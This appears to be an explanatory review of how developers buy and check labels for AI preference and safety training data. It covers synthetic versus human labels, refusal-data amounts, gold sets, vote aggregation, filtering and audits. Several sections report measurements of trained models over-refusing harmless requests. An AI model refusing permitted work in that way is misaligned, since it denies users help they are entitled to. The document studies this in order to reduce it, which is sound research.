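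These results make a good case for starting with synthetic data on a small budget. They are weaker evidence about when human data becomes worth buying. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that human data needs roughly a hundred times the synthetic budget to catch up on helpfulness, but they tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000. Human data could have caught up at $4,000, for example, and the experiment would not have shown it.

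### Testing the assumptions

The $1.30 price comes from an older Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, producing roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. Holding such a conversation is different work from choosing between two finished answers. The collections in the study also differ greatly from one another. An average HelpSteer3 example is about 1,050 tokens long, against 180 in Anthropic's preference data, so it takes much longer to read. Another collection, SHP, infers preferences from Reddit scores and needed no annotators.

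Banerjee and colleagues checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern throughout. That range is narrow, since Lambert's estimates for preference data run from about $1 to more than $10, but higher prices for human labels would only strengthen the case for synthetic data. Human pairs would have to fall to 4 cents each for 10,000 of them to cost $400, the amount that bought most of the synthetic benefit. The TikTok workers' labels cost close to that, but they were only ten-second judgements.

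The price of synthetic labels also depends on how many times the judge votes. For helpfulness, writing the conversations cost about $16 and judging them cost $1,053, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. On average, 92% of the votes agreed with the majority, so a single vote would usually give the same label and reduce the price to about a twentieth of a cent per pair. A developer could spend the savings on a better judge or generator.

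A better generator might change the result more than anything else. The study's generator was small even for an open model, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger one might raise the plateau. The plateau found with this generator is therefore not evidence about synthetic data in general.

Using a model as the evaluator is harder to justify. Banerjee and colleagues checked it by labelling 50 comparisons per task themselves. On helpfulness, the evaluator agreed with the two researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, the figures were 78% and 66%, against 60% between the researchers. The evaluator is thus about as reliable as a person on these tasks, but neither is very reliable. Samples of 50 are also too small to show whether the evaluator favours one kind of training data.

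The summarization test may have favoured synthetic data because the prompts used for labelling and scoring were so similar. The labelling prompt for synthetic summaries lists coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria, and gives little weight to polished prose or the poster's tone. The prompt used to score the trained models repeats most of this, sometimes word for word, and adds rules about length and format. Synthetic training data therefore reflected nearly the same standard as the test, while the people who labelled the human summaries had never seen that standard. This could help explain why human data never matched synthetic data on summarization, even with 10,000 human pairs, about as many as $200 buys in synthetic ones. A small test with human evaluators would have been more useful than testing another budget level.

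The two studies also compare different things. In the TikTok study, people and models labelled the same comments, so any difference comes from the labels. In the preference study, the conversations and answers differ as well. A base model that imitates the synthetic answers is learning from a model already trained to chat, which could account for much of the early improvement even if the labels were poor.

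Human labels did not guarantee quality. Training on SHP, which uses Reddit votes, left all three models worse than before. A Reddit comment can score highly because it is funny or because many people saw it, and a forum comment is a poor example of how an assistant should answer. Restricting SHP to four question-and-answer forums and to clear differences in score did not fix the problem. Moral labels taken from Reddit votes, like some of those in ETHICS, are worth testing on a small model first.

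### Why the mixtures failed

Banerjee and colleagues tried splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending between 95% and 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that they made up most of every dataset except the summarization mixture with 99% of spending on human data. For helpfulness, spending 95% on human data buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones, while spending 99% buys 9,900 human pairs and nearly 13,000 synthetic ones.

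No mixture of human and synthetic data had a higher average win rate than the better of the two used alone, and several did worse than both. When Llama was trained on a mixture, its summaries won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best amount of synthetic data. Every mixture kept at least 95% of the human pairs, so adding synthetic examples to almost the same human data made the model worse.

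The two sources may have trained models to write in incompatible styles. On helpfulness, models trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 288 tokens per answer, while those trained on synthetic data averaged 82. Training data that mixes the two styles at random doesn't indicate which one to use.

Banerjee and colleagues advise developers to commit to one source. Their experiment doesn't fully support this advice, because it tested only random mixtures of unrelated human and synthetic pairs. People can instead correct the synthetic labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels everything. A reward model trained on those labels then identifies the pairs that the language model probably got wrong, and people relabel only those. According to the paper, this matches the quality of full human annotation with less than half of the human work. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing small amounts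 of targeted human data next.

### How many safety examples are enough?

No published study seems to have compared human and synthetic labels at equal budgets for harmlessness or refusals. Banerjee and colleagues took their test prompts only from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, so their curves may not apply to harmlessness. A helpful answer can nearly always be improved a little, whereas a model either gives instructions for a crime or doesn't, and too much training on refusals makes it refuse harmless requests.

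The evidence on how many examples a developer needs is much better, and the number is small. In the best-known early experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) trained three models on 20,000 general instructions plus a varying number of safety examples. The requests in the safety examples came from the same Anthropic project that supplied the $1.30 price. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed.

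Trained without any safety examples, one of the models gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made the responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the training data, made them substantially safer. Scores on general tests stayed about the same.

Over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues measured it with 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest, such as where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the training data, the model responded to more than half of these questions as if they were dangerous. The researchers suspect the training data contained too few harmless requests like these.

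The form of the requests mattered too. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") were less likely than models trained on instructions to refuse the same request when it was phrased as an instruction ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Even the model without safety training usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, yet it would write a text supporting the claim if told to. A dataset that teaches a model to give the right verdict may therefore do little to change which requests it helps with.

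STAR-1 also made reasoning models much safer with only 1,000 examples. At this scale, price matters less than it does for preference data, and it is more useful to focus on which examples to buy.

### What the examples contain

Newer experiments suggest that the wording of refusals can matter more than their number. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) made three versions of each response in the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data, one with only the apology ("I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you with that request"), one with only the reason, and one with both. They trained four newer models on 256 to 2,048 of these examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B properly answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

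| Safety examples | Apology only | Apology and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 34% | 66% |

In every row, the model complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in either test, so 256 examples were already enough to keep harmful compliance low. More apologies only made it refuse more harmless requests. Reasons without apologies largely avoided this problem on this model, although the other three models still refused more harmless requests as the number of examples grew. Reasons that named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than vague ones about "this kind of behavior".

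The evaluation counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, so the absolute figures probably exaggerate the problem. The comparison between columns is still a reason to be wary of stock refusals like those in Anak Baik. Removing the apologies makes models slightly less safe. On one set of malicious requests, two of the four models complied with 11% or 12% when trained on 512 reasons alone.

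Kim and Kim kept the number of ordinary instructions fixed, so the share of safety examples rose from 20% to 67% as they added more. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, suggests that the share matters. Its developers greatly increased the number of refusals while keeping the amount of general data fixed, so the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the general share fixed most of this, but the model still refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of such requests. They used only 34 prompts to measure over-refusal at this stage, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact size of the effect.

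A fixed number or percentage is therefore a poor guide on its own. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing the 2023 experiment, gives a rule of thumb that making refusals about 5% of the data is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. This is a sensible starting point for the amount of refusal data, but it doesn't specify what the rest of the data should contain.

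Harmless requests that look harmful seem to be an especially good use of that space. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built LIS, a set of 2,400 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless look-alikes. They trained the same Llama model on LIS and, for comparison, on 2,400 examples of only one kind. The rates below are averages over several tests.

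| Training examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| All look-alikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless look-alikes halved over-refusals but added about two unsafe answers per hundred. STAR-1 shows a similar trade-off.

Much larger datasets added little. Li and colleagues trained two models on TRIDENT-Edge, an older set of about 19,000 harmful requests, and on a random sample of 2,400. Compared with the sample, the full set lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 2.3% to 2.0% on one model and from 5.1% to 2.8% on the other. LIS also gave a better overall balance between kinds of error than WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 examples and takes about 290 times as much computing time to train on. But that balance depends on how much weight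 each kind of error gets. The second model, when trained on LIS, gave unsafe answers to 9.7% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate with the full TRIDENT-Edge set.

Developers can also choose examples that address a particular model's weaknesses. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied chat models that lose some of their safety when someone fine-tunes them for an ordinary task. Mixing in some safety data is a common remedy, but random samples from public datasets gave very uneven results and sometimes made matters worse. The researchers instead had the model answer each harmful request in the dataset, then looked for requests where its answer was furthest from the safe one. They measured this distance by checking whether the model's internal activity looked more like refusal or compliance.

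With safety examples from BeaverTails equal to 1% of the data, harmful prompts succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average of 59% of the time across seven tasks when the examples were chosen at random, and 14% when the selection was targeted. Both selections contain the same number of labels from the same public dataset, so the improvement required no new annotation, only the computing time to run the model on the candidate examples.

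## How is label quality checked without an expert reading every item?

An expert can read a few hundred rows of a dataset but rarely a hundred thousand. Dataset makers therefore use cheaper controls first and reserve the expert for small samples. They write guidelines, test the labellers, collect several labels for the same item and filter the results. Each step misses some kinds of error, and a few introduce new ones.

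### Guidelines and simple questions

Vague guidelines cause errors that are hard to fix later, because there is no agreed answer to check a label against. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. When annotators ranked answers to requests about self-harm, some preferred answers with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users outside the US. Fixing such errors often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

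The OpenAI team tried to remove such gaps by splitting its policy into small pieces. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy assigns each category one of three responses: comply, refuse briefly ("hard refusal"), or refuse with more care ("soft refusal"). In a soft refusal about self-harm, for example, the model acknowledges the user's distress but gives no methods.

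The team then turned the policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, which it calls propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user's values." Simple rules combine the answers into a ranking. If a request calls for a hard refusal, a plain refusal ranks highest, a judgemental refusal lower, and a response that provides the forbidden content lowest.

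According to Mu and colleagues, language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. Results from the two-question form in the TikTok study were consistent with this. Narrow questions also make disagreements easier to fix. If two people rate a response 3 and 5 out of 7, you can't tell why from the scores, but if they disagree only on whether the response is judgemental, the guidelines probably need a better example of judgemental language.

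### Choosing the labellers

The next control is a test that people must pass before they start labelling. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to watch a tutorial, read the instructions and label one research abstract. Applicants also needed at least 3,000 accepted tasks on the platform and an approval rate of at least 98%.

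The researchers kept checking workers after the test. They released the work in four batches of 50 abstracts, and after each batch one of them labelled ten abstracts by hand. They calculated each worker's accuracy on those ten, how often the worker agreed with the majority, and how often the worker chose "other", which should be rare. They then looked at the work of the 30 people with the most suspicious scores on each measure. Careless workers lost access to later batches but were still paid. In total, one person labelled 40 abstracts to check the work of 415 people.

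Skipping most of these steps can produce unreliable labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used Mechanical Turk workers with minimal qualifications to judge whether one text was factually consistent with another. The researchers rejected obviously invalid work, but the remaining labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, meaning agreement was barely better than chance. The task differed from the one in He and colleagues' study, so the lack of training may not fully explain the low agreement.

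Language models that label data also need to be tested. When Mu and colleagues tried four sizes of model on their propositions, average accuracy rose with size from 44%, which is worse than random guessing, to 68%, 75% and 94%.

### A gold set for a model grader

In OpenAI's system, a small gold set supports a very large number of labels. The researchers had a model write responses with various good and bad features, then judged by hand which propositions were true of each. They labelled 518 responses: 268 to requests the model should answer, 132 to requests that call for a hard refusal and 118 to requests that call for a soft one. They then adjusted the grader's prompts by hand until its answers matched theirs as closely as possible.

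The grader then scored responses during reinforcement learning. For each proposition, it estimated the probability that the statement was true. The reward for a response was

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the $\phi_i$ are the grader's probabilities, and the rest combine several of these probabilities into classes such as "ideal". The weights $w_i$ set how much each $\phi_i$ counts. The researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 requests, then chose weights that ranked the ideal response first. They used the 518 labels only to tune the grader, and no person ranked the training responses.

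Members of the team then compared three models without knowing which was which. This table shows what they found.

| Training data | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance between safety and over-refusal, although human labels produced the safest model. On unsafe requests from real users, 99.8% of responses from the model trained with human labels were free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rule-based rewards. A developer who cares far more about missed refusals than about over-refusal might reasonably prefer human labels.

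The human labels had also caused the first model trained on them to refuse every harmless request in the evaluation set. The annotators had been told to collect varied responses, but the data had too few examples in which refusing a harmless request received a low mark. Checking individual rows would not have revealed this problem, because the model would have learned to refuse too much even if every label had been correct.

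The grader's reported accuracy of 93.6% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers measured it on the same 518 responses they had used to adjust the prompts. A developer could avoid this by tuning the prompts on two thirds of the gold set and testing them once on the rest. The responses were also synthetic, and a refusal written to sound judgemental may be easier to recognize than one that is slightly condescending by accident.

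Small errors also add up when a label depends on several answers. If a grader gets each of five propositions right 93.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 72% of the time. Using probabilities instead of firm answers reduces this effect, because a doubtful proposition then changes the reward less.

Mu and colleagues used the same grader in training and in some of their tests, and they warn that its errors in the two may be correlated. If the grader overlooks a certain kind of harmful answer, training will not discourage that kind of answer and those tests will not count it. The human comparison is therefore more convincing.

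### Majority votes and weighted votes

Asking several labellers about each item can correct individual mistakes. The simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. Suppose three people decide whether a request is harmful, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

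If three people each label items with 80% accuracy and make their errors independently, taking the majority vote raises accuracy to 89.6%. With five such people, it would reach 94.2%. But if the three people always make the same errors, accuracy stays at 80%, and the developer has paid for two extra labels per item without improving it.

People can make the same errors without copying each other, because some requests mislead nearly everyone. Suppose 70% of requests are easy and all three people get them right, while each person has only a one in three chance of being right on the other 30%. Each person is still right 80% of the time. But the majority vote is right on only 26% of the hard requests, which brings its overall accuracy to 78%, slightly worse than one person's.

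A majority vote also gives careless labellers as much influence as careful ones. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each labeller is, without needing a gold set, and weights their votes accordingly. A program starts by treating the majority verdicts as provisionally true. It counts how often each labeller marks the harmful requests as harmful and the harmless ones as harmless, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each verdict. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

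For example, suppose the program has estimated that Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Chloe 60%. Ana marks a request as harmful, while Ben and Chloe mark it as harmless. If half of all requests are harmful, the odds that this one is harmful are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

That gives an 80% probability that the request is harmful, so Ana's label outweighs the other two. If only a tenth of all requests are harmful, the first fraction becomes 0.1/0.9, the probability falls to 31%, and the verdict changes to harmless. The method also estimates the share of harmful requests from the data.

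Dawid-Skene estimates separate error rates for harmful and harmless items, so it can adjust for people who are unusually strict or lenient, like some of the workers in the TikTok study. But it needs items that several people have labelled, so it could not have helped with that study's training comments, which had only one human label each. It also doesn't check labels against an outside standard, so if most labellers misread a rule in the same way, it will rate the one who read it correctly as unreliable.

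A study by He and colleagues compared eight ways of combining labels, including these two. Crowd workers sorted 3,177 pieces of research abstracts into five types, such as method or finding. The task had two versions, and each produced 20 labels per piece. The crowd's labels alone reached at most 81.5% accuracy, and GPT-4's alone reached 83.6%. When GPT-4's labels were added to the crowd's, the best method reached 87.5% and another reached 87.0%.

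The crowd and GPT-4 worked well together because the crowd was better at recognizing findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. But the other six methods did not beat GPT-4 alone, so the choice of method mattered as much as the extra labels. Choosing a method requires a gold set, and a developer who tries eight methods on a small one may pick a method that scored best by luck. The experiment is from 2023, and crowd labels might help newer models less.

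A vote can consist entirely of models. In *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, Liu and Hou (2026) combined the labels of twelve small open models on the same kind of task and report accuracy close to GPT-4's at 3% of its cost. On their new dataset, however, they used GPT-4's own labels as the correct answers, so the score there measures how well the small models imitate GPT-4, which was wrong about one time in six in the earlier study.

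Liu and Hou also found that the twelve models' labels were only weakly correlated. They suggest that this diversity helps, and it can, but low agreement may also mean that many of the labels are wrong. Two labellers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of items. A developer needs models that are usually right and rarely wrong about the same items, and can check this only with a gold set.

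### When paid annotators use AI

Three annotators' votes provide little more evidence than one if they all ask the same chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that annotators use AI. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI's models. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happens "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

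Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The company also requires contractors to install time-tracking software, according to *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI to Do Their Old Jobs* (Tangermann, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. A spokeswoman said some contractors had used AI to rate the outputs of AI models. This is the same kind of work as labelling, but none of these accounts reports how often it happens.

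*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how common the problem is, at least for written answers. It surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed answers written by a language model. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years of experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to using language models for open-ended questions.

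Workers' use of AI is difficult to detect. The researchers who had noticed it most often mentioned a typical writing style and unusually fast work, each named by 64%. Under the internal OpenAI rules that Cox quotes, reviewers should not use detection software because it is unreliable. They should judge the overall pattern and should not tell contractors what made them suspicious. Withholding the reasons makes detection harder to evade, but it also leaves an honest worker little chance to answer a mistaken accusation.

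Ordinary gold items, which have known answers, are good at catching workers who don't try. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes choose answers at random or pick the worst one on purpose. Someone choosing at random between two answers has less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or more out of 20 gold items right. But a worker who copies from a good chatbot will pass easily, and this is hard to detect in moral labels because "harmful" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. A developer can still look at how long each item took, or ask for a short written reason that reviewers can read, although a chatbot can write that too.

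It might work better to include some items that popular chatbots get wrong and careful people get right. The TikTok comments about border control are a possible example, since two models marked far more of them as hostile than the crowdworkers did. A worker whose labels repeat the models' errors on such items is probably using a chatbot. Finding these items takes expert time, and they stop being useful when the models improve.

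Crowdworkers who secretly use AI can also spoil the comparison between human and model labels. If they produce the gold set with the same model that the developer is checking as a grader, agreement will be high because the model is being compared with its own labels. Gold labels should therefore come from people the developer knows, or from supervised sessions, even if the other labels come from a crowdwork platform.

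### What agreement rules throw away

Some dataset makers keep an item only if nearly all the labellers agree. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *BABELSAFE*, a collection of 51,000 safe and unsafe examples in 13 language settings. They took their safety rules from official documents in each language. Five models from different companies then received each item with the relevant rule and judged whether the item broke it. The researchers kept an item only if at least four of the five agreed.

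If five models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least four will agree on the wrong label for only about one item in 2,000. In the human check, ten annotators who spoke the language judged each of 80 items per language, and their labels matched the models' 81.6% of the time. Some of the mismatches are surely human mistakes, but there are enough of them to give reason to doubt that the models' errors are independent.

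Such a rule does not remove items at random. For example, five models might label 9,000 easy requests and 1,000 hard ones, each model being right 97% of the time on the easy requests and 60% of the time on the hard ones, with independent errors.

| | Before | Kept by the rule | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 9,000 | 8,924 | almost none |
| Hard requests | 1,000 | 424 | 87 |

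The rule removes fewer than 1% of the easy requests and more than half of the hard ones. About a fifth of the hard requests it keeps, 87 in all, have the wrong label. Overall accuracy is still 99% because so few of the hard requests are left.

As a result, training data contains few examples near the line between acceptable and unacceptable, where they would help a model most, and test data makes every model look better than it is. ETHICS has the same weakness. In BabelSafe, the rule partly defeats the researchers' plan, because they deliberately wrote many borderline requests and responses.

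A cheap improvement is to save the rejected items in a separate file with all five votes. An expert can then read a sample to see whether the models disagreed because the item was badly written, the rule was unclear or the question was hard. Badly written items can be removed and unclear rules rewritten. The hard questions are worth paying an expert to label.

### Filtering generated examples

Many synthetic datasets, including STAR-1 and SpecAlign, use a model to reject bad examples. Few papers check whether the rejected examples were actually bad. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) did so for pairs of customer-service conversations. A model wrote instructions telling an agent to be good, average or bad at something, such as friendliness. The agent then handled the same task under two of these instructions, and the conversation in which it had been told to perform better was labelled "better".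 No one had yet looked at the conversations, so the label was based only on the instructions.

Two models then compared the conversations in turn, and the program discarded the pair if either model disagreed with the label. To test the filters, six people judged 150 pairs, with three people judging each pair, and the researchers counted how often the majority agreed with the label.

| Stage | Pairs left | Correct labels | Accuracy |
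|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 | 73.3% |
| After the first filter | 114 | 96 | 84.2% |
| After the second filter | 104 | 88 | 84.6% |

The first filter removed 22 wrong labels and 14 correct ones, which raised accuracy by 11 points. The second rejected ten pairs, eight of which had correct labels, so it caught only two of the 18 wrong labels that the first had missed. Its accuracy gain of 0.4 points is far too small to distinguish from chance. A second filter often adds less than expected, because the errors that pass the first are the ones that models have trouble detecting.

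Losing eight correct pairs hardly matters when PADMÉ's whole dataset of 1,000 pairs cost $23.63. The loss matters more if the filter tends to reject one kind of correct example. In a moral dataset, a strict filter might reject most of the helpful answers to alarming but harmless requests. The remaining labels would look accurate, and the model would learn to over-refuse. An expert can spot this by reading 50 rejected examples as well as 50 accepted ones.

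When a pair failed, the program generated a new one from the same instructions, up to twice. These retries produced 230 of the final 1,000 pairs, but the human check covered only first attempts. As with the translations in Anak Baik, retrying may have let more bad examples through. The share of pairs that passed fell from 68% on the first attempt to 36% on the third, which suggests that the remaining tasks were harder.

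Chang and colleagues tested only friendliness, clarity and whether the agent solved the customer's problem. They recommend testing the method on criteria such as toxicity or safety, where a model may not follow the instruction to behave badly. If it refuses, the conversation labelled "worse" could be the better of the two.

### Finding errors in existing labels

A similar comparison can find mistakes in a dataset that someone else has labelled. Nahum and colleagues gave four language models four versions of a prompt, averaged the resulting probabilities to get one label, and compared it with the original. They did this for 160 examples from each of four public datasets on factual consistency. Two of the researchers then reviewed the examples where the labels differed, without knowing which label was the original and which came from the models.

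The original label was wrong for between 6% and 21% of the examples, depending on the dataset. Across all four datasets, when the models disagreed with the original label, the label was wrong less than half the time, so a developer who always trusted the models would have introduced more errors than they fixed. But when the models disagreed with more than 95% confidence, the original label was wrong more than two thirds of the time.

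This makes the method a good way to choose what an expert reads first. If it flags 500 rows in a dataset of 20,000 and half of the flagged rows are mislabelled, the expert finds 250 errors. If 5% of the whole dataset is mislabelled, 500 random rows would contain only about 25.

Nahum and colleagues also tried correcting training data automatically. Reversing the labels that conflicted with the models' high-confidence predictions improved a small classifier more than deleting those rows, and the largest improvement from either method was about 4%. Reversing labels at random made the classifier worse. Automatic reversal is riskier with moral labels because a confident model may be applying a different rule. GPT-5.2 would presumably have reversed many of the crowdworkers' lenient labels on the TikTok border comments.

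The method also misses every error that the models share with the original labellers, because nobody reviews the rows where they agree. The error rates of 6% to 21% are therefore minimums for those samples. This gap also affects one of the paper's best-known results, that GPT-4's score rose by up to 15% after the researchers corrected the test labels. GPT-4 was one of the four models used to select labels for review, so the corrections were likely to favour it. For a fair estimate, the researchers would also have needed to review some rows where the models agreed with the original labels.

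### The final audit

The last control is for an expert to label a random sample from the finished dataset. The sample must be random to estimate the overall error rate. It can't include rows chosen because a model flagged them, since those contain far more errors than usual.

Suppose an expert checks 300 random rows and finds 15 wrong labels, or 5%. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different rate, so the audit should report a range. A standard choice is the exact 95% interval, which Nahum and colleagues used. Its lower end is the error rate at which a sample of 300 would contain 15 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would contain 15 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Here the interval runs from about 3% to 8%, or roughly 3,000 to 8,000 wrong labels in a dataset of 100,000 rows.

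Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many rows, so at $5 a row the audit would cost $6,000 instead of $1,500. The size of the dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so an audit of 300 rows is almost as informative for a dataset of 100,000 rows as for one of 5,000.

A random sample is much less useful for rare categories. If requests about weapons make up 2% of the data, a sample of 300 rows will include only about six of them. Even if all six labels are right, the category's error rate could be high. If 39% of the labels in the category were wrong, all six would still be right about one time in 20.

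Rare but serious categories need their own samples. Finding no errors in 60 random rows from the weapons category would be good evidence that its error rate is below 5%, and finding none in 300 would be good evidence that it is below about 1%. The sample should not depend entirely on the dataset's category column, because a request about weapons may be labelled "chemistry". A keyword search of the other categories can find some of these mislabelled requests.

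The developer then has to weight the results by each group's share of the data when combining them. Suppose the expert finds 12 errors in 300 rows from the other categories (4%) and 20 errors in 100 rows about weapons (20%). Weapons make up only 2% of the data, so the overall estimate is 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 20%, or 4.3%. Pooling the samples without weights would give 32 errors in 400 rows, or 8%, which is too high. The 4.3% looks reassuring despite the high error rate for weapons, which is a good reason to report the 20% separately.

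The expert auditing a sample should choose each label before seeing the existing one. A second expert is useful for at least part of the sample. The two researchers who reviewed the disputed labels for Nahum and colleagues agreed on only 76% of the examples at first and on 93% after discussing them. An audit by one expert would have counted some of those disagreements as label errors.

Raw agreement can also hide problems with a rare label. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human majority verdicts on responses to requests that combined text and images.

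| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response relevant to the request? | 93.33% | 0.630 |
| Does the response contain a refusal? | 93.89% | 0.870 |

The researchers attribute the lower kappa to the fact that most responses were relevant. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 0.82 for relevance and 0.53 for refusals, which fits a sample with about 90% relevant responses and roughly a 60–40 split between refusals and other responses.

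All the published percentages are multiples of 1/180, so the sample probably had 180 responses. If so, GPT-4o and the human majority disagreed on 12 responses about relevance and 11 about refusals. But each would have marked only about 18 responses as irrelevant, agreeing on about 12 of them. For refusals, each would have given the less common answer nearly 70 times, agreeing on more than 60. Counts like these are easier to interpret than kappa, and an audit can report them at no extra cost. If the rare label is "harmful", they show how many of the harmful requests the cheap labels found.

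## Do cheap labels capture moral judgement or only the verdict?

An expert audit can miss that a dataset's labels rest on bad reasons, because the auditor compares only the verdicts. Two labellers might both mark a request as harmful, one because someone could get hurt and the other because it contains the word "kill". If the user does want to hurt a neighbour, both labels are right, and nothing in the dataset row shows that the labellers had different reasons.

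### Same verdict, different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, measured how far the reasons differ. They selected 500 scenarios from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, that seemed to depend on a moral consideration rather than on common knowledge or a single telling word. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each scenario and gave their reasons. Seven language models did the same task with the same answer options.

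The verdicts of the three leading commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of the scenarios, about as often as pairs of annotators agreed (88.1%). The four open models matched the majority on 78.5% to 85.9%. One of them, Gemma 12B, matched the majority on only 50.5% of the well-being scenarios, which is no better than guessing.

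The paper also reports a kappa of about 0.85 between each commercial model and the majority but only 0.755 among the annotators, which makes the models look more reliable than the people. Most of this difference comes from chance agreement, which the published figures imply is 0.22 for the models and 0.51 for the people. The models' figure is probably lower because it pools all five parts, each with its own label names. With chance agreement at 0.51, the models' kappa would be about 0.77.

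Annotators chose their reasons from a list in three of the five parts. For everyday morality, they could tick any of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues compared the ticks with Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of principles that both labellers ticked by the number that at least one of them ticked:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

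If one labeller ticks harm and promise-keeping and another ticks harm and respect, they share one of the three principles ticked, so the overlap is 0.33. Where labellers could pick only one reason, the table gives the share of matching choices instead.

| Reasons compared | Among people | Among commercial models | Among open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
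| Principles, duty (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Why an excuse works or fails (matches) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Why a claim is fair or unfair (matches) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

In every row, the commercial models are more alike than people are. A developer who has three of them vote will therefore get reasons that look well supported but come from much the same outlook.

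One scenario from the duty part shows that annotators and models can agree on a verdict but differ on the reason. Someone asks a driver whether they are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the driver says no, because they stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse. They then had to classify it as making the duty impossible, irrelevant to the duty, morally right or morally wrong. Two of the three annotators chose "irrelevant", since stealing a car does not exempt anyone from the toll, but every model chose "morally wrong".

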